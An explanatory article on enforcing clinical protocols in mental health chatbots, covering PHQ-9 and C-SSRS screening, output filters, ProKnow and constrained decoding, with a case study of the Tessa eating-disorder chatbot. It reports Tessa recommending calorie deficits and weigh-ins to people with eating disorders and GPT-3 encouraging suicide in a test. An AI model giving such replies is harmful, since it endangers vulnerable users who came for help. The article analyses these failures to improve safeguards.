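# Making mental health chatbots follow clinical protocols

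## What clinical protocols require and where software can enforce them

A clinical protocol is a written procedure that sets out what a clinician must ask, do or avoid in a given situation. Mental health services rely on protocols most where a mistake can be fatal. For example, when a patient mentions suicide, a protocol tells the nurse what to ask next. Mental health chatbots used to follow scripts too. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports that rule-based programs dominated the field until 2023, when developers began turning to language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. By 2024, language models featured in 45% of studies of mental health chatbots, up from 16% in 2022.

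A language model writes fluent and often sympathetic replies, but its design doesn't ensure that it follows a protocol. Developers therefore add runtime constraints, which are limits applied during the conversation rather than through training beforehand. What a constraint can achieve depends on what the protocol requires and where in the software the constraint acts.

### Screening instruments

A screening instrument is a validated questionnaire with fixed items and scoring, which clinicians use to find people who need a fuller assessment. For depression, the usual choice is the PHQ-9, the nine-item depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, energy, appetite, self-blame, concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. The patient marks how often each one has been a problem over the last two weeks: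 not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and the developers' manual, *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, pairs each band of scores with a proposed action.

| PHQ-9 score | Severity | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None or minimal | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | Watchful waiting; repeat the questionnaire at follow-up |
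| 10–14 | Moderate | Treatment plan; consider counselling, follow-up, medication |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | Active treatment with medication, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | Start medication at once; in some cases, fast referral to a specialist |

The GAD-7 is a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with the same four answers. Total scores range from 0 to 21, with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

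The performance of an instrument like this is measured by its sensitivity, the share of real cases it identifies, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly rules out. In *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001), mental health professionals interviewed 580 patients without knowing their questionnaire scores. At a cut-off of 10, the questionnaire correctly identified 88% of the patients with major depression and 88% of those without it. Lowering the cut-off to 9 raised sensitivity to 95% but reduced specificity to 84%, while a cut-off of 15 gave a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 95%. A later pooled analysis of 42 studies, summarised in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, put both sensitivity and specificity at 85% for the cut-off of 10.

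Despite those percentages, about two in three positive results came from patients without major depression. Only 41 of the 580 patients had it. Of those, 36 scored 10 or more, but so did 67 of the other patients. Half of those 67 had a lesser depressive disorder. When a condition is uncommon, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms, and the same applies to software that scans messages for signs of danger.

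The ninth item of the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of being "better off dead" or of self-harm. When clinicians use the questionnaire for a provisional diagnosis, they count this item if the thoughts were present at all, but count the other symptoms only if they were present more than half the days. According to the manual, a positive answer to item 9 calls for follow-up, and a final decision about the actual risk requires a clinical interview.

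Item 9 is a fairly imprecise screen for suicide risk. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (Chung, Hanley and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a dedicated suicide-risk scale in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. Item 9 flagged 846 people and the dedicated scale flagged 312. Sensitivity was 74.7% and specificity 74.1%, so item 9 picked up roughly 233 of the 312, missed about 79, and flagged some 600 people whom the fuller scale did not. It misses a larger share of patients who later attempt suicide. *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon and colleagues, 2016) followed 509,945 outpatients who completed more than 1.2 million questionnaires. Higher answers to item 9 were associated with much higher risk over the next two years, yet 39% of the suicide attempts within 30 days of a questionnaire came from people who had answered "not at all". Counting only the two highest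 answers as positive would have cut sensitivity from 61% to about 35%, which is a good reason to act on a score of 1.

The dedicated scale in Chung's comparison was the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which has a short screening version with six questions. In the primary-care edition of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), the clinician first asks about a wish to be dead and then about actual thoughts of suicide. If the answer to the second question is yes, the clinician asks whether the person has considered how, has some intention of acting, has worked out a plan, and has ever done or prepared anything to end their life. If the answer is no, the clinician skips to the last of these questions, so everyone is asked about past behaviour, including people who deny any current thoughts of suicide.

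### Escalation pathways and treatment guidelines

An escalation pathway is the steps that must follow a sign of danger. Typically the clinician asks further questions, grades the risk, offers a crisis line or a safety plan, and brings in someone qualified to take over. The C-SSRS form includes one possible version of the later steps. A yes to any of the first three questions leads to a behavioural health referral. Intent, a plan, or suicidal behaviour in the past three months leads to a consultation and patient safety precautions. Columbia University also publishes a general edition that sorts people into low, moderate and high risk.

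Health services commonly use the two instruments in sequence. *Implementation of collaborative care for depression in VA HIV clinics* describes how staff in the US veterans' health system ask the first two PHQ items plus item 9, and follow a positive item 9 with the C-SSRS. In a South African trial of digital insomnia therapy, *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, any item 9 score above 0 prompted the C-SSRS. The researchers excluded people who reported specific intent or recent suicidal behaviour and referred them for care. They also excluded anyone who declined to answer the follow-up questions, so a missing answer was not treated as a safe one. The last step of the pathway needs staff. In *Depressive symptoms among patients with cancer receiving palliative care*, 13 of 90 patients endorsed item 9, and all 13 had a psychiatric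 assessment the same day. A chatbot cannot arrange that at night unless somebody is on call.

The safety plan, a short document that a person at risk fills in with a clinician, looks like the easiest part of the pathway to hand to software. The *Stanley-Brown Safety Plan* (Stanley and Brown, 2021) starts with personal warning signs, then things the person can do alone to take their mind off their problems, then people and places that offer distraction. The full intervention also covers professional contacts and making the person's surroundings safer. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a study of 1,640 emergency patients at five veterans' hospitals, in which those who received a plan and structured follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months than those who received usual care. Across studies in adults, the relative risk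 is 0.57, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*.

That result may not carry over to a chatbot. The veterans' study tested the plan together with phone calls from staff, so it doesn't show the effect of the plan alone. The benefit also may not extend to young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no association between safety planning alone and fewer suicide attempts, although the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias.

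Treatment guidelines recommend what care to give for each condition. They are looser than questionnaires or pathways, and harder to turn into code because their criteria mix numbers with judgement. In the PHQ-9 table above, for example, a program can check whether a score is 20 or more, but the manual reserves fast referral to a specialist for patients with "severe impairment or poor response to therapy", which someone has to judge. Guidelines also contain prohibitions. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* reports that recent guidelines for young people advise against using risk scales to predict future suicide, and instead recommend a full psychosocial assessment and a jointly written safety plan. A developer who used a C-SSRS grade to decide that a teenager needed no further help would break such a guideline even while following the instrument.

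### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its input is the prompt: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else the developer has added. From that input the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

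P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose the developer's instructions include "always ask item 9 in its exact wording". That sentence becomes part of the prompt and changes the probability of every token in the reply. Replies that contain the exact wording become much more probable. Replies that paraphrase it, soften it or leave it out become less probable but remain possible, and no separate component checks the finished reply against the instruction. The user's messages are in the same prompt and shift the same probabilities, sometimes in the opposite direction. If a distressed user begs to talk about something else, a change of subject becomes a very natural continuation.

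Small failure rates add up over a long conversation. If a model followed an instruction in 99 out of 100 replies, and its lapses were independent, only about 60% of 50-reply conversations would have no lapses (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Real lapses probably cluster in difficult conversations, so most conversations would go better than this figure suggests and the difficult ones worse. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness of sampling, but the resulting reply can still be wrong.

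Testing can show that lapses are rare. In *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built to give the PHQ-9 in conversation, with a detailed prompt governing the order of the questions. They acknowledge that language models' output inherently varies at random, so they froze the prompt, ran the whole procedure repeatedly and read the logs. They saw no substantive departures from the sequence, which is decent evidence about the conversations they ran but cannot rule out a lapse in a later one.

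### Where a constraint can act

A user might write, late in a conversation about work, that they have hardly slept and no longer see the point of anything. A developer can intervene in five places between that message and the chatbot's reply.

1. Before the language model runs, a risk classifier can label the message by the danger it signals. If the label is serious enough, ordinary code can set the model aside and send a reply that clinicians wrote in advance.
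2. A state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of stages, can choose what the conversation must do next. In the interview system of Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, any sign of suicidal thoughts moves the user to a deeper set of risk questions, and changing the subject does not get them out of it.
3. In the prompt, the developer can add instructions for this particular stage, along with passages that retrieval has found in a chosen document store, such as a therapy manual or a list of helplines. Both make a suitable reply likelier, in the way described above.
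4. During generation, constrained decoding can block every token that would break a specified format or grammar. This is the one method that does push the probability of a forbidden continuation to zero, though only for rules that a developer can state in terms of tokens.
5. After generation, a check can inspect the draft and release it, replace it or send it back. The check may be plain code that looks for a required phone number, or an LLM judge, meaning a second language model that decides whether the reply meets a standard.

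A developer can also write every reply beforehand instead of using a language model. The 18 studies that Morales Gil and colleagues reviewed include both kinds of chatbot, but they do not settle which is better at screening, because the review reports measures that can't be compared. For rule-based programs, it reports internal consistency, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items correlate with one another. For language models, it reports sensitivity (84% to 93%) and specificity (80% to 96%) for depression and anxiety.

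### An exact rule and an uncertain reading

Suppose a user answers the nine PHQ-9 items with 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The total is 8, which is "mild", and the proposed action for mild depression is to wait and repeat the questionnaire later. But the last answer is a 1 on item 9. A chatbot that looked only at the total would send this person away with advice to check in again. The protocol needs a rule that ignores the total, and a programmer can write it in a few lines:

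```python
answers = [1, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1]
item_9 = answers[8]          # Python counts from 0

if item_9 >= 1:
    ask_follow_up_risk_questions()
else:
    report_severity(sum(answers))
```

The comparison `item_9 >= 1` always returns true when item 9 is scored 1, however long the conversation has lasted and whatever else the user has written. A rule layer is ordinary program code outside the model that uses stated conditions like this one to determine what must happen next.

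On a paper form the 1 is a tick in a box. In a conversation the user types something, and a program has to turn it into a number. Say the answer to item 9 is "it crosses my mind now and then, I suppose, but it's nothing". "Now and then" sounds like several days, which would be a 1. "It's nothing" could lead a model to record a 0. The line that matters has moved to an earlier point in the program:

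```python
item_9 = read_answer(message)    # a language model returns 0, 1, 2, 3 or None

if item_9 is None or item_9 >= 1:
    ask_follow_up_risk_questions()
```

If `read_answer` returns 0, the comparison is false and the program skips the follow-up questions, just as its author intended. A one-point error hardly matters in a total out of 27, but on item 9 it can decide whether anyone asks about suicide. The `None` case helps somewhat because it makes the rule fail-closed, meaning the program treats anything it cannot determine as the more dangerous case, much as the South African researchers treated people who declined to answer. However, it doesn't catch answers that the program misreads with confidence.

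The model's errors also compound those of item 9 itself. In the study by Chung and colleagues, about 233 of the 312 patients whom the C-SSRS identified gave a positive answer to item 9. A model that correctly read 95% of positive answers, a hypothetical but fairly generous figure, would pass on about 221 of them. Overall sensitivity would then drop from 75% to 71%, even if the rule applied to those answers worked perfectly.

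A developer can remove the reading step by showing four buttons instead of a text box. The rule then receives the number the user chose, as on paper. But the user can no longer answer in their own words, which is much of the reason for using a language model, and a clinician loses the chance to notice a typed remark like "it's nothing" later.

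## Tessa: a pre-written chatbot that gained a generative component

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, let users type anything, but researchers had written its replies in advance, so it could not invent advice. In 2022 the company that ran Tessa added a component that could write new replies, and by May 2023 the chatbot was recommending weight loss to people with eating disorders.

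### The programme and its trial

Tessa began as a cheaper way to deliver Student Bodies, an online prevention course based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but moderators cost too much for a large population. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they turned the course into Body Positive, an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as the thin ideal, critical comments, exercise and healthy eating. They meant it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

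Tessa sent a short message, the user typed an answer, and Tessa sent the next message in the script. The software belonged to X2AI, later renamed Cass, and came with general-purpose modules that certain keywords triggered. One responded to swearing, and another, the crisis module, asked about suicidal thoughts.

Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, tested the programme in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to The Hospitalist, the women were 21 on average, and 352 got the chatbot while 348 went on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. Overall eating disorder symptoms had also improved more in the chatbot group at three months (by 0.29 standard deviations), but the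 difference was not significant at six months. The researchers found no difference between the groups in depression, anxiety or how much the women had internalised the thin ideal.

The most encouraging result was that, at six months, the odds of still being free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The difference in percentages is smaller than that ratio may suggest. If 85% of the waiting-list group had stayed well, for example, about 92% of the chatbot group would have, which would still be a useful gain for a cheap program.

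A waiting list is a weak comparison, however, because the women on it received nothing. The benefit could have come from Tessa's content or simply from having some programme to follow. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) recommends comparing such chatbots with one that gives advice on an unrelated subject.

### Praise in the wrong place

Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 users sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Seven members of Chan and colleagues' team also reviewed the transcripts monthly for six months, looking for technical faults and replies that did not fit. The reviews took at most 60 hours in total.

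Most of the trouble came from answers that the scriptwriters had not foreseen. They had reasonably assumed that users who completed an exercise deserved encouragement, so they wrote a lot of it into the script. One prompt asked users to write about a time when they had felt best about their body. When one user recalled being underweight, Tessa replied, "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident", and suggested working towards feeling that way more often. Tessa also told a user to pat herself on the back after she answered a prompt for a small healthy-eating goal by saying that her goal was not to eat.

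Both replies are fine on their own. A clinician would probably have approved them, because each suits the user's answer that its author had in mind. Writing every reply in advance prevents invented advice, but a reply that is harmless in one conversation can still do harm in another.

The team made three main repairs. They replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording, so that the reply about the eating goal became "Thanks for taking the time to think about this". They also made more use of valence detection, a machine-learning feature of the X2AI platform that labelled each answer as positive, negative or unsure, and wrote different replies for different labels. In outline, the repaired program worked like this:

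```python
tone = read_valence(message)         # "positive", "negative" or "unsure"
reply = PREPARED_REPLIES[step][tone]
```

Every reply still comes from the prepared list. But a program now has to interpret the user's words before choosing a reply, and it can misread them, as a program can with a typed answer to the PHQ-9. When one user turned down a challenge with "No, sorry", the detector labelled the answer positive and Tessa congratulated her.

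The third repair was to switch off modules that the programme didn't need. One had treated "change the subject" as a command to leave the conversation when a user was describing how she would respond to a friend's negative body talk. The team left the crisis module on, even though a false alarm had driven one user away. She had written that such conversations only hurt her, and the module reacted to the phrase by asking whether she had thought about taking her life. It continued in a loop for ten more lines after she said no, and she wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back.

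The crisis module fired nine times in the study, or about once in 5,800 comments. Chan and colleagues do not report how many of the nine were real emergencies, or whether the module missed any. The low count could mean that few users were in danger or that the keywords were too narrow, and only a search for missed cases would show which.

By 10 March 2020, the team had made many of the changes. They then reviewed another 26,305 comments and found only a few minor errors. That is a good record, though the reviewers relied on their own judgement and did not measure how well they agreed with each other. They also had no data on whether the changes made the programme more effective.

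The repairs made Tessa less responsive. Neutral replies are safe after almost any answer because they don't address what the user said. Thanking someone for thinking about a goal of not eating no longer rewards the goal, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't challenge the goal either. When users asked questions, Tessa said it had no good answer and returned them to the script. The researchers concluded that errors increase as conversations grow longer and more complex, and that this kind of chatbot is best at giving information and holding simple exchanges.

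### The generative feature

In February 2022 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that had funded Tessa's development, put the chatbot on its website. Over the next 15 months more than 5,000 people used it, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

At some point in 2022, Cass upgraded its systems. Its founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told the reporter behind Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. The feature addressed the very weakness that Chan and colleagues had found, Tessa's inability to answer questions. It also ended the guarantee that came with a fixed list. A simplified version of such a change takes only a few lines:

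```python
if is_question(message):
    reply = generate_answer(message)     # new text that nobody has reviewed
else:
    reply = PREPARED_REPLIES[step][tone]
```

In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone helpline, who had just formed a union, that the helpline would close and Tessa would take over around 1 June. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the helpline's six employees and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people the year before. Former workers called the move anti-union, which NEDA denied, citing rising call numbers, waiting times and legal liability. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who had helped lead Tessa's development, told The New York Times that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. Its trial had enrolled women at risk of an eating disorder, but many people who seek help from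 an eating disorder charity already have one.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa for healthy eating tips and whether she could lose weight safely without engaging her eating disorder. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Tessa said yes and recommended a daily calorie deficit, weekly weigh-ins and body measurements. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and got similar advice.

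Sarah Chase, a NEDA vice-president, had earlier assured a reporter that the chatbot "can't go off script". According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, Chase publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, then apologised and deleted her comments after Maxwell produced screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May 2023.

Nobody has established how many people received this advice or how it affected them. Another charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, said that its helpline took calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa. Rauws told The New York Times that the feature had departed from its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the 28,000 messages that Tessa received over the last weekend in May would have produced about 28 bad replies. The average also hides the risk to people who asked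 about weight, the users who matter most here. Maxwell and Conason both asked about it and got diet advice, which suggests that the failure rate for such questions was far higher than 0.1%.

### Who authorised the change

Rauws said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. She told The New York Times she was waiting for Cass to explain how the content had got into "a closed program". Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had used only pre-programmed responses because they did not think AI was ready for people with eating disorders.

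There were reports of two earlier incidents. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs an eating disorder association in Massachusetts, said Tessa had urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it had come from the prepared script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA notified Cass of an answer from the generative feature that broke the charity's guidelines. Thompson said she did not know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen the feature give a bad answer months before Maxwell did, though they may not have realised that a generative model had produced it.

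The contract and the messages between the two organisations could settle most of this, but neither side has made them public. The accounts agree that the researchers who had tested Tessa were not the people who changed it, which is the most important point for anyone who commissions a chatbot. A runtime constraint lasts only as long as nobody alters the software around it. Sharp and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a trial's results will still hold after an upgrade. The women in Tessa's trial had used a program without the generative feature.

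Chan and colleagues describe Tessa as a "hybrid" of fixed rules and some AI features. This is more accurate than Sharp and colleagues' further claim that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it already used an AI algorithm to detect tone. Sharp and colleagues cite its cheerful reply to a user who had written that she hated her appearance, but Chan and colleagues show that the reply was a fixed line in the script, so a program with no AI would have sent the same words. The tone detector could pick the wrong prepared reply, but it could not compose diet advice.

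Because Tessa's original replies came from a fixed list, NEDA could have used a few lines of code to compare each outgoing message with the list and block anything that wasn't on it. This would have stopped every generated answer from the first day, provided the check ran somewhere Cass could not switch it off without NEDA knowing.

### A filter around the model

A list check doesn't work for a chatbot that is supposed to write its own replies. For that case, Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose middleware, software that sits between the user and the model. The middleware first searches the user's message for forbidden words and number patterns, such as calorie targets. If the message passes, the model writes an answer and adds a verdict in a fixed format, stating whether the answer is safe and which rules it breaks. The middleware withholds the answer if the verdict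 is "unsafe" or unreadable, so the design is fail-closed. Finally, it searches the answers that the model marked safe for forbidden words and numbers.

Reddy and Reddy compared this single-call verdict with five alternatives that were simpler or needed more computation. They had a language model write 100 test messages, including 50 requests for diet advice or other unsafe content, and ran all the tests on Gemma 2, a small model from Google.

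| Set-up | Unsafe messages blocked (of 50) | Tokens used, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model without safety rules | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strict safety instructions in the prompt | 11 | 1.4 |
| Keyword filter on the user's message | 26 | 1.0 |
| Model judges the user's message | 47 or 50 | 2.1 |
| Separate model call judges the draft reply | 50 | 2.1 |
| Answer and verdict in one call | 50 | 1.5 |

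(Reddy and Reddy give 47 in their text and 50 in their results table for the model that judged users' messages.)

Strict instructions alone blocked only 22% of the unsafe messages. A larger model would probably have followed them more often, but no prompt can guarantee that a model won't give a particular reply. The keyword filter missed nearly half of the unsafe messages, mostly because people can ask for diet advice indirectly.

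The perfect scores should be treated with some caution. Fifty successes out of fifty are statistically compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 6%, even if the test messages resemble what real users write. More seriously, Reddy and Reddy publish no false-alarm figures for the 50 safe messages. A filter that blocked every message would also score 50 out of 50, but it would turn away everyone who came for help. The same small model wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed its own errors. The prototype also lacked crisis detection, handover to a human and any memory of warning signs earlier in the conversation.

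Reddy and Reddy describe Tessa as a scripted program and "not a GenAI chatbot", which contradicts what Rauws said about his own product. Their filter is better suited to the generative version. A search for forbidden words would have caught the calorie advice but not Tessa's praise for the user who remembered being underweight, because the praise was harmful as a response to what she had written. A judge that reads both messages might catch this, but the test didn't include cases like that. Because the vendor can change a filter in its own software, Reddy and Reddy also call for reviews of every update and a quick way to undo one. In later projects, clinicians have written the safety rules themselves.

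### Woebot

Woebot, the best-known scripted therapy chatbot, shut down for different reasons. Woebot Health launched it on Facebook Messenger in 2017. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* describes typical sessions in its trial as lasting five to ten minutes, with a mood check-in followed by a guided CBT conversation. The app suggested other help if users disclosed a risk. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a related product for postpartum depression its Breakthrough Device designation, which recognizes promising devices but does not authorize their sale. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the app would close on 30 June.

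Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed its closure on the cost and difficulty of getting FDA marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that this was already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and that the FDA's lack of guidance on testing language models made it worse. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also links the closure to a wider preference for more adaptive systems. Neither explanation suggests that Woebot's scripts had failed its users.

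Scripted chatbots for eating disorders have remained in use after both closures. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* evaluates one that is open to the public. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) tests another on people waiting for treatment. Chatbots of this type often offer buttons, so the scriptwriter can prepare a suitable reply to every possible answer, which Tessa's scriptwriters could not do.

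## ProKnow and constrained decoding: limiting which words the model can produce

Buttons limit what a user can enter. A developer can instead let the user type freely and limit what the language model can write. ProKnow, an early attempt from 2023, scored each candidate question on how well it fitted clinical material. Constrained decoding is stricter because it prevents the model from producing certain words, and several large model providers now offer it as a standard feature.

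### ProKnow

In *ProKnow*, Roy, Rawte and colleagues (2023) set out to make a model ask follow-up questions in the order a clinician would. Mental health chatbots of the time mostly avoided diagnosis, with good reason. When Nabla, a Paris healthcare technology company, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, the model answered a question about suicide by encouraging it.

The team started from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Two resident psychiatrists collected questions that expand on each item, partly from search-engine suggestions, and put them in order. Two senior psychiatrists wrote the guidelines for this work and approved or rejected the results. For the first GAD-7 item, about feeling nervous, anxious or on edge, the order is:

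1. Does the person feel this way?
2. How often, or how strongly?
3. What might be causing it?
4. Which remedies has the person tried?
5. Are there other symptoms, such as jitters or dread?

A paraphrasing program then expanded the psychiatrists' questions into 800,000 examples, far more than four people could check.

To choose the next question, the ProKnow algorithm adds up four scores for each candidate q:

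score(q) = probability(q) + order(q) + knowledge(q) + safety(q)

- Probability is the language model's own estimate of how likely q is to follow the previous question.
- Order compares q's place in the psychiatrists' sequence with that of the previous question.
- Knowledge measures how closely q resembles the concepts in a collection of mental health terms.
- Safety compares q with a "safety lexicon", a word list that the team drew from the two questionnaires with clinicians' help.

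Because the algorithm adds the scores, a question can do badly on safety and still win on the other three.

The examples show an improvement. When a patient reported little interest or pleasure in anything, one model without the algorithm followed up with "Did you check your dopamine?" With the algorithm, it offered to ask how long the patient had lacked interest in things they used to enjoy. Roy and colleagues report that, across their models, the algorithm made questions 89% safer and cut ordering errors by 96%, though both figures are less meaningful than they seem.

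The safety measure counts the terms in a question that do not match the lexicon. For one model, the average fell from 2.0 unmatched terms per question to 0.17, and the other models improved by similar proportions. So "89% safer" means the questions contained about 89% fewer terms outside the lexicon. A dismissive question such as "Isn't everyone anxious?" would score well, since "anxious" is in the lexicon. In their examples, Roy and colleagues treat "risky behaviors" as unsafe because the phrase is not in the lexicon, though a clinician may well need to ask about them. They also used the same lexicon to choose the questions and to score them, so a large improvement was almost certain. They acknowledge that experts need to validate the measure.

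The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the safety score. The text treats lexicon words as safe, but the printed algorithm picks the question that has the least overlap with the lexicon. A program that followed it would avoid words like "anxious" and "panic attacks". In a test that added the scores one at a time, the lexicon score cut one model's unmatched terms from 2.5 to 0.2, which could hardly have happened if the code had avoided lexicon words, so the printed formula is probably a misprint. The published sample of the lexicon also seems to have its two rows swapped, with "melancholy" under anxiety and "terrified" under depression.

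The ordering result has a different weakness, which is that the error was already small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.006 and 0.013 before the team added the algorithm, so a 96% cut changes very little. The baselines also differ between two of the results tables. One model starts at 0.008 in the first and at 0.0001 in the second, where the algorithm brings no improvement. Roy and colleagues report a bad outcome 18% of the time, often because the program ranked a question wrongly. For example, it gave "Do you feel nervous?" and "Do you feel nervous often?" the same rank, although the first should come earlier.

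No patients took part in these experiments. The most useful part of ProKnow is probably the psychiatrists' ordered list of questions, and a developer who has such a list doesn't need a score to follow it, because ordinary code can present the questions in the right order every time.

### How constrained decoding works

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure for constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, a separate program tries adding every token in the vocabulary to the text so far and checks whether the result still satisfies the rules. The software sets the probability of each failing token to zero, then draws the next token from the rest.

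The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software rescales them. If P(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability P′(v) is:

P′(v) = P(v) / Z if v is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Z is the sum of P(v) over all allowed tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, point out that at least one allowed token must have a probability above zero, or the software would have no token to draw.

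The checking program has to consider how the text could still be completed, as well as what the model has already written. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose it has written "1+2". A plus sign would now be a mistake, because it would leave the even number 2 in the sum. Another 2 is fine, because the model could still finish with "1+221". A decoder that checks at every step whether a valid completion is still possible can only return an output that satisfies the rule.

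That guarantee covers only what a developer can define formally. Nagy and colleagues can enforce not just the syntax of computer code but also some properties of its meaning, such as whether two programs are equivalent, because those properties have exact definitions. Nobody has an exact definition of a kind reply, or a procedure for checking whether a statement about a user's state of mind is true. A grammar can force a risk assessment to contain the word "low", "moderate" or "high", but it can't ensure that the model picks the right one.

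Many model services also let developers ban individual words (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). However, the model can still express the same idea in other words. Reddy and Reddy's keyword filter had the same weakness.

At the other extreme, a grammar could force the model to write a PHQ-9 item word for word. Welleck and colleagues mention that when only one token is allowed, the software can accept it without running the model. If the whole sentence is fixed, a developer might as well store it and print it. Constrained decoding is more useful when the model has to choose among a few permitted options, such as when it turns a typed answer into a questionnaire score.

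### Coding "maybe sometimes?"

Suppose a chatbot asks a PHQ-9 question and the user types "maybe sometimes?". The program prompts a language model to label the reply A, B, C or D, which stand for the questionnaire's four answers. The model's most probable output is the word "unclear", which we can treat as a single token. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Code | Model's probability | Only A to D allowed | "Unclear" also allowed |
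|---|---|---|---|
| A: not at all | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| B: several days | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| C: more than half the days | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| D: nearly every day | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Unclear | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

With only A to D allowed, Z is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.52. The probability of B rises to 0.25 / 0.52, or about 0.48, which is about the same as "unclear" had before. If the software always takes the most probable token, it records a B. The record then looks the same as if the user had typed "several days", so a clinician who reads it later has no reason to ask again.

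The consequences can be worse on item 9, because the program skips the follow-up questions about suicide when the software records A. If the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it records A 19% of the time. Adding "unclear" to the grammar reduces that to 10%. The program can then treat "unclear" like `None` in the earlier fail-closed rule and ask the follow-up questions.

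Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the correct output less likely if the grammar allows that output, because masking divides its probability by a number no greater than 1. The proof doesn't cover this case because the correct output was "unclear" and the grammar allowed only A to D, which reduced the probability of "unclear" from 0.48 to zero.

If the model chooses the extra option too often, the chatbot will keep repeating its questions, which would quickly become tiresome over nine items. The option also can't prevent a confident misreading. If the model wrongly gives A a probability of 0.95, the software will almost always record an A under either grammar.

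A low Z could serve as another warning. In this example, the mask removed 48% of the model's probability, which suggests that the permitted codes fit the answer badly. A developer could log Z and treat a low value as "unclear", but Welleck and colleagues report that commercial model services increasingly withhold the probabilities needed to calculate it.

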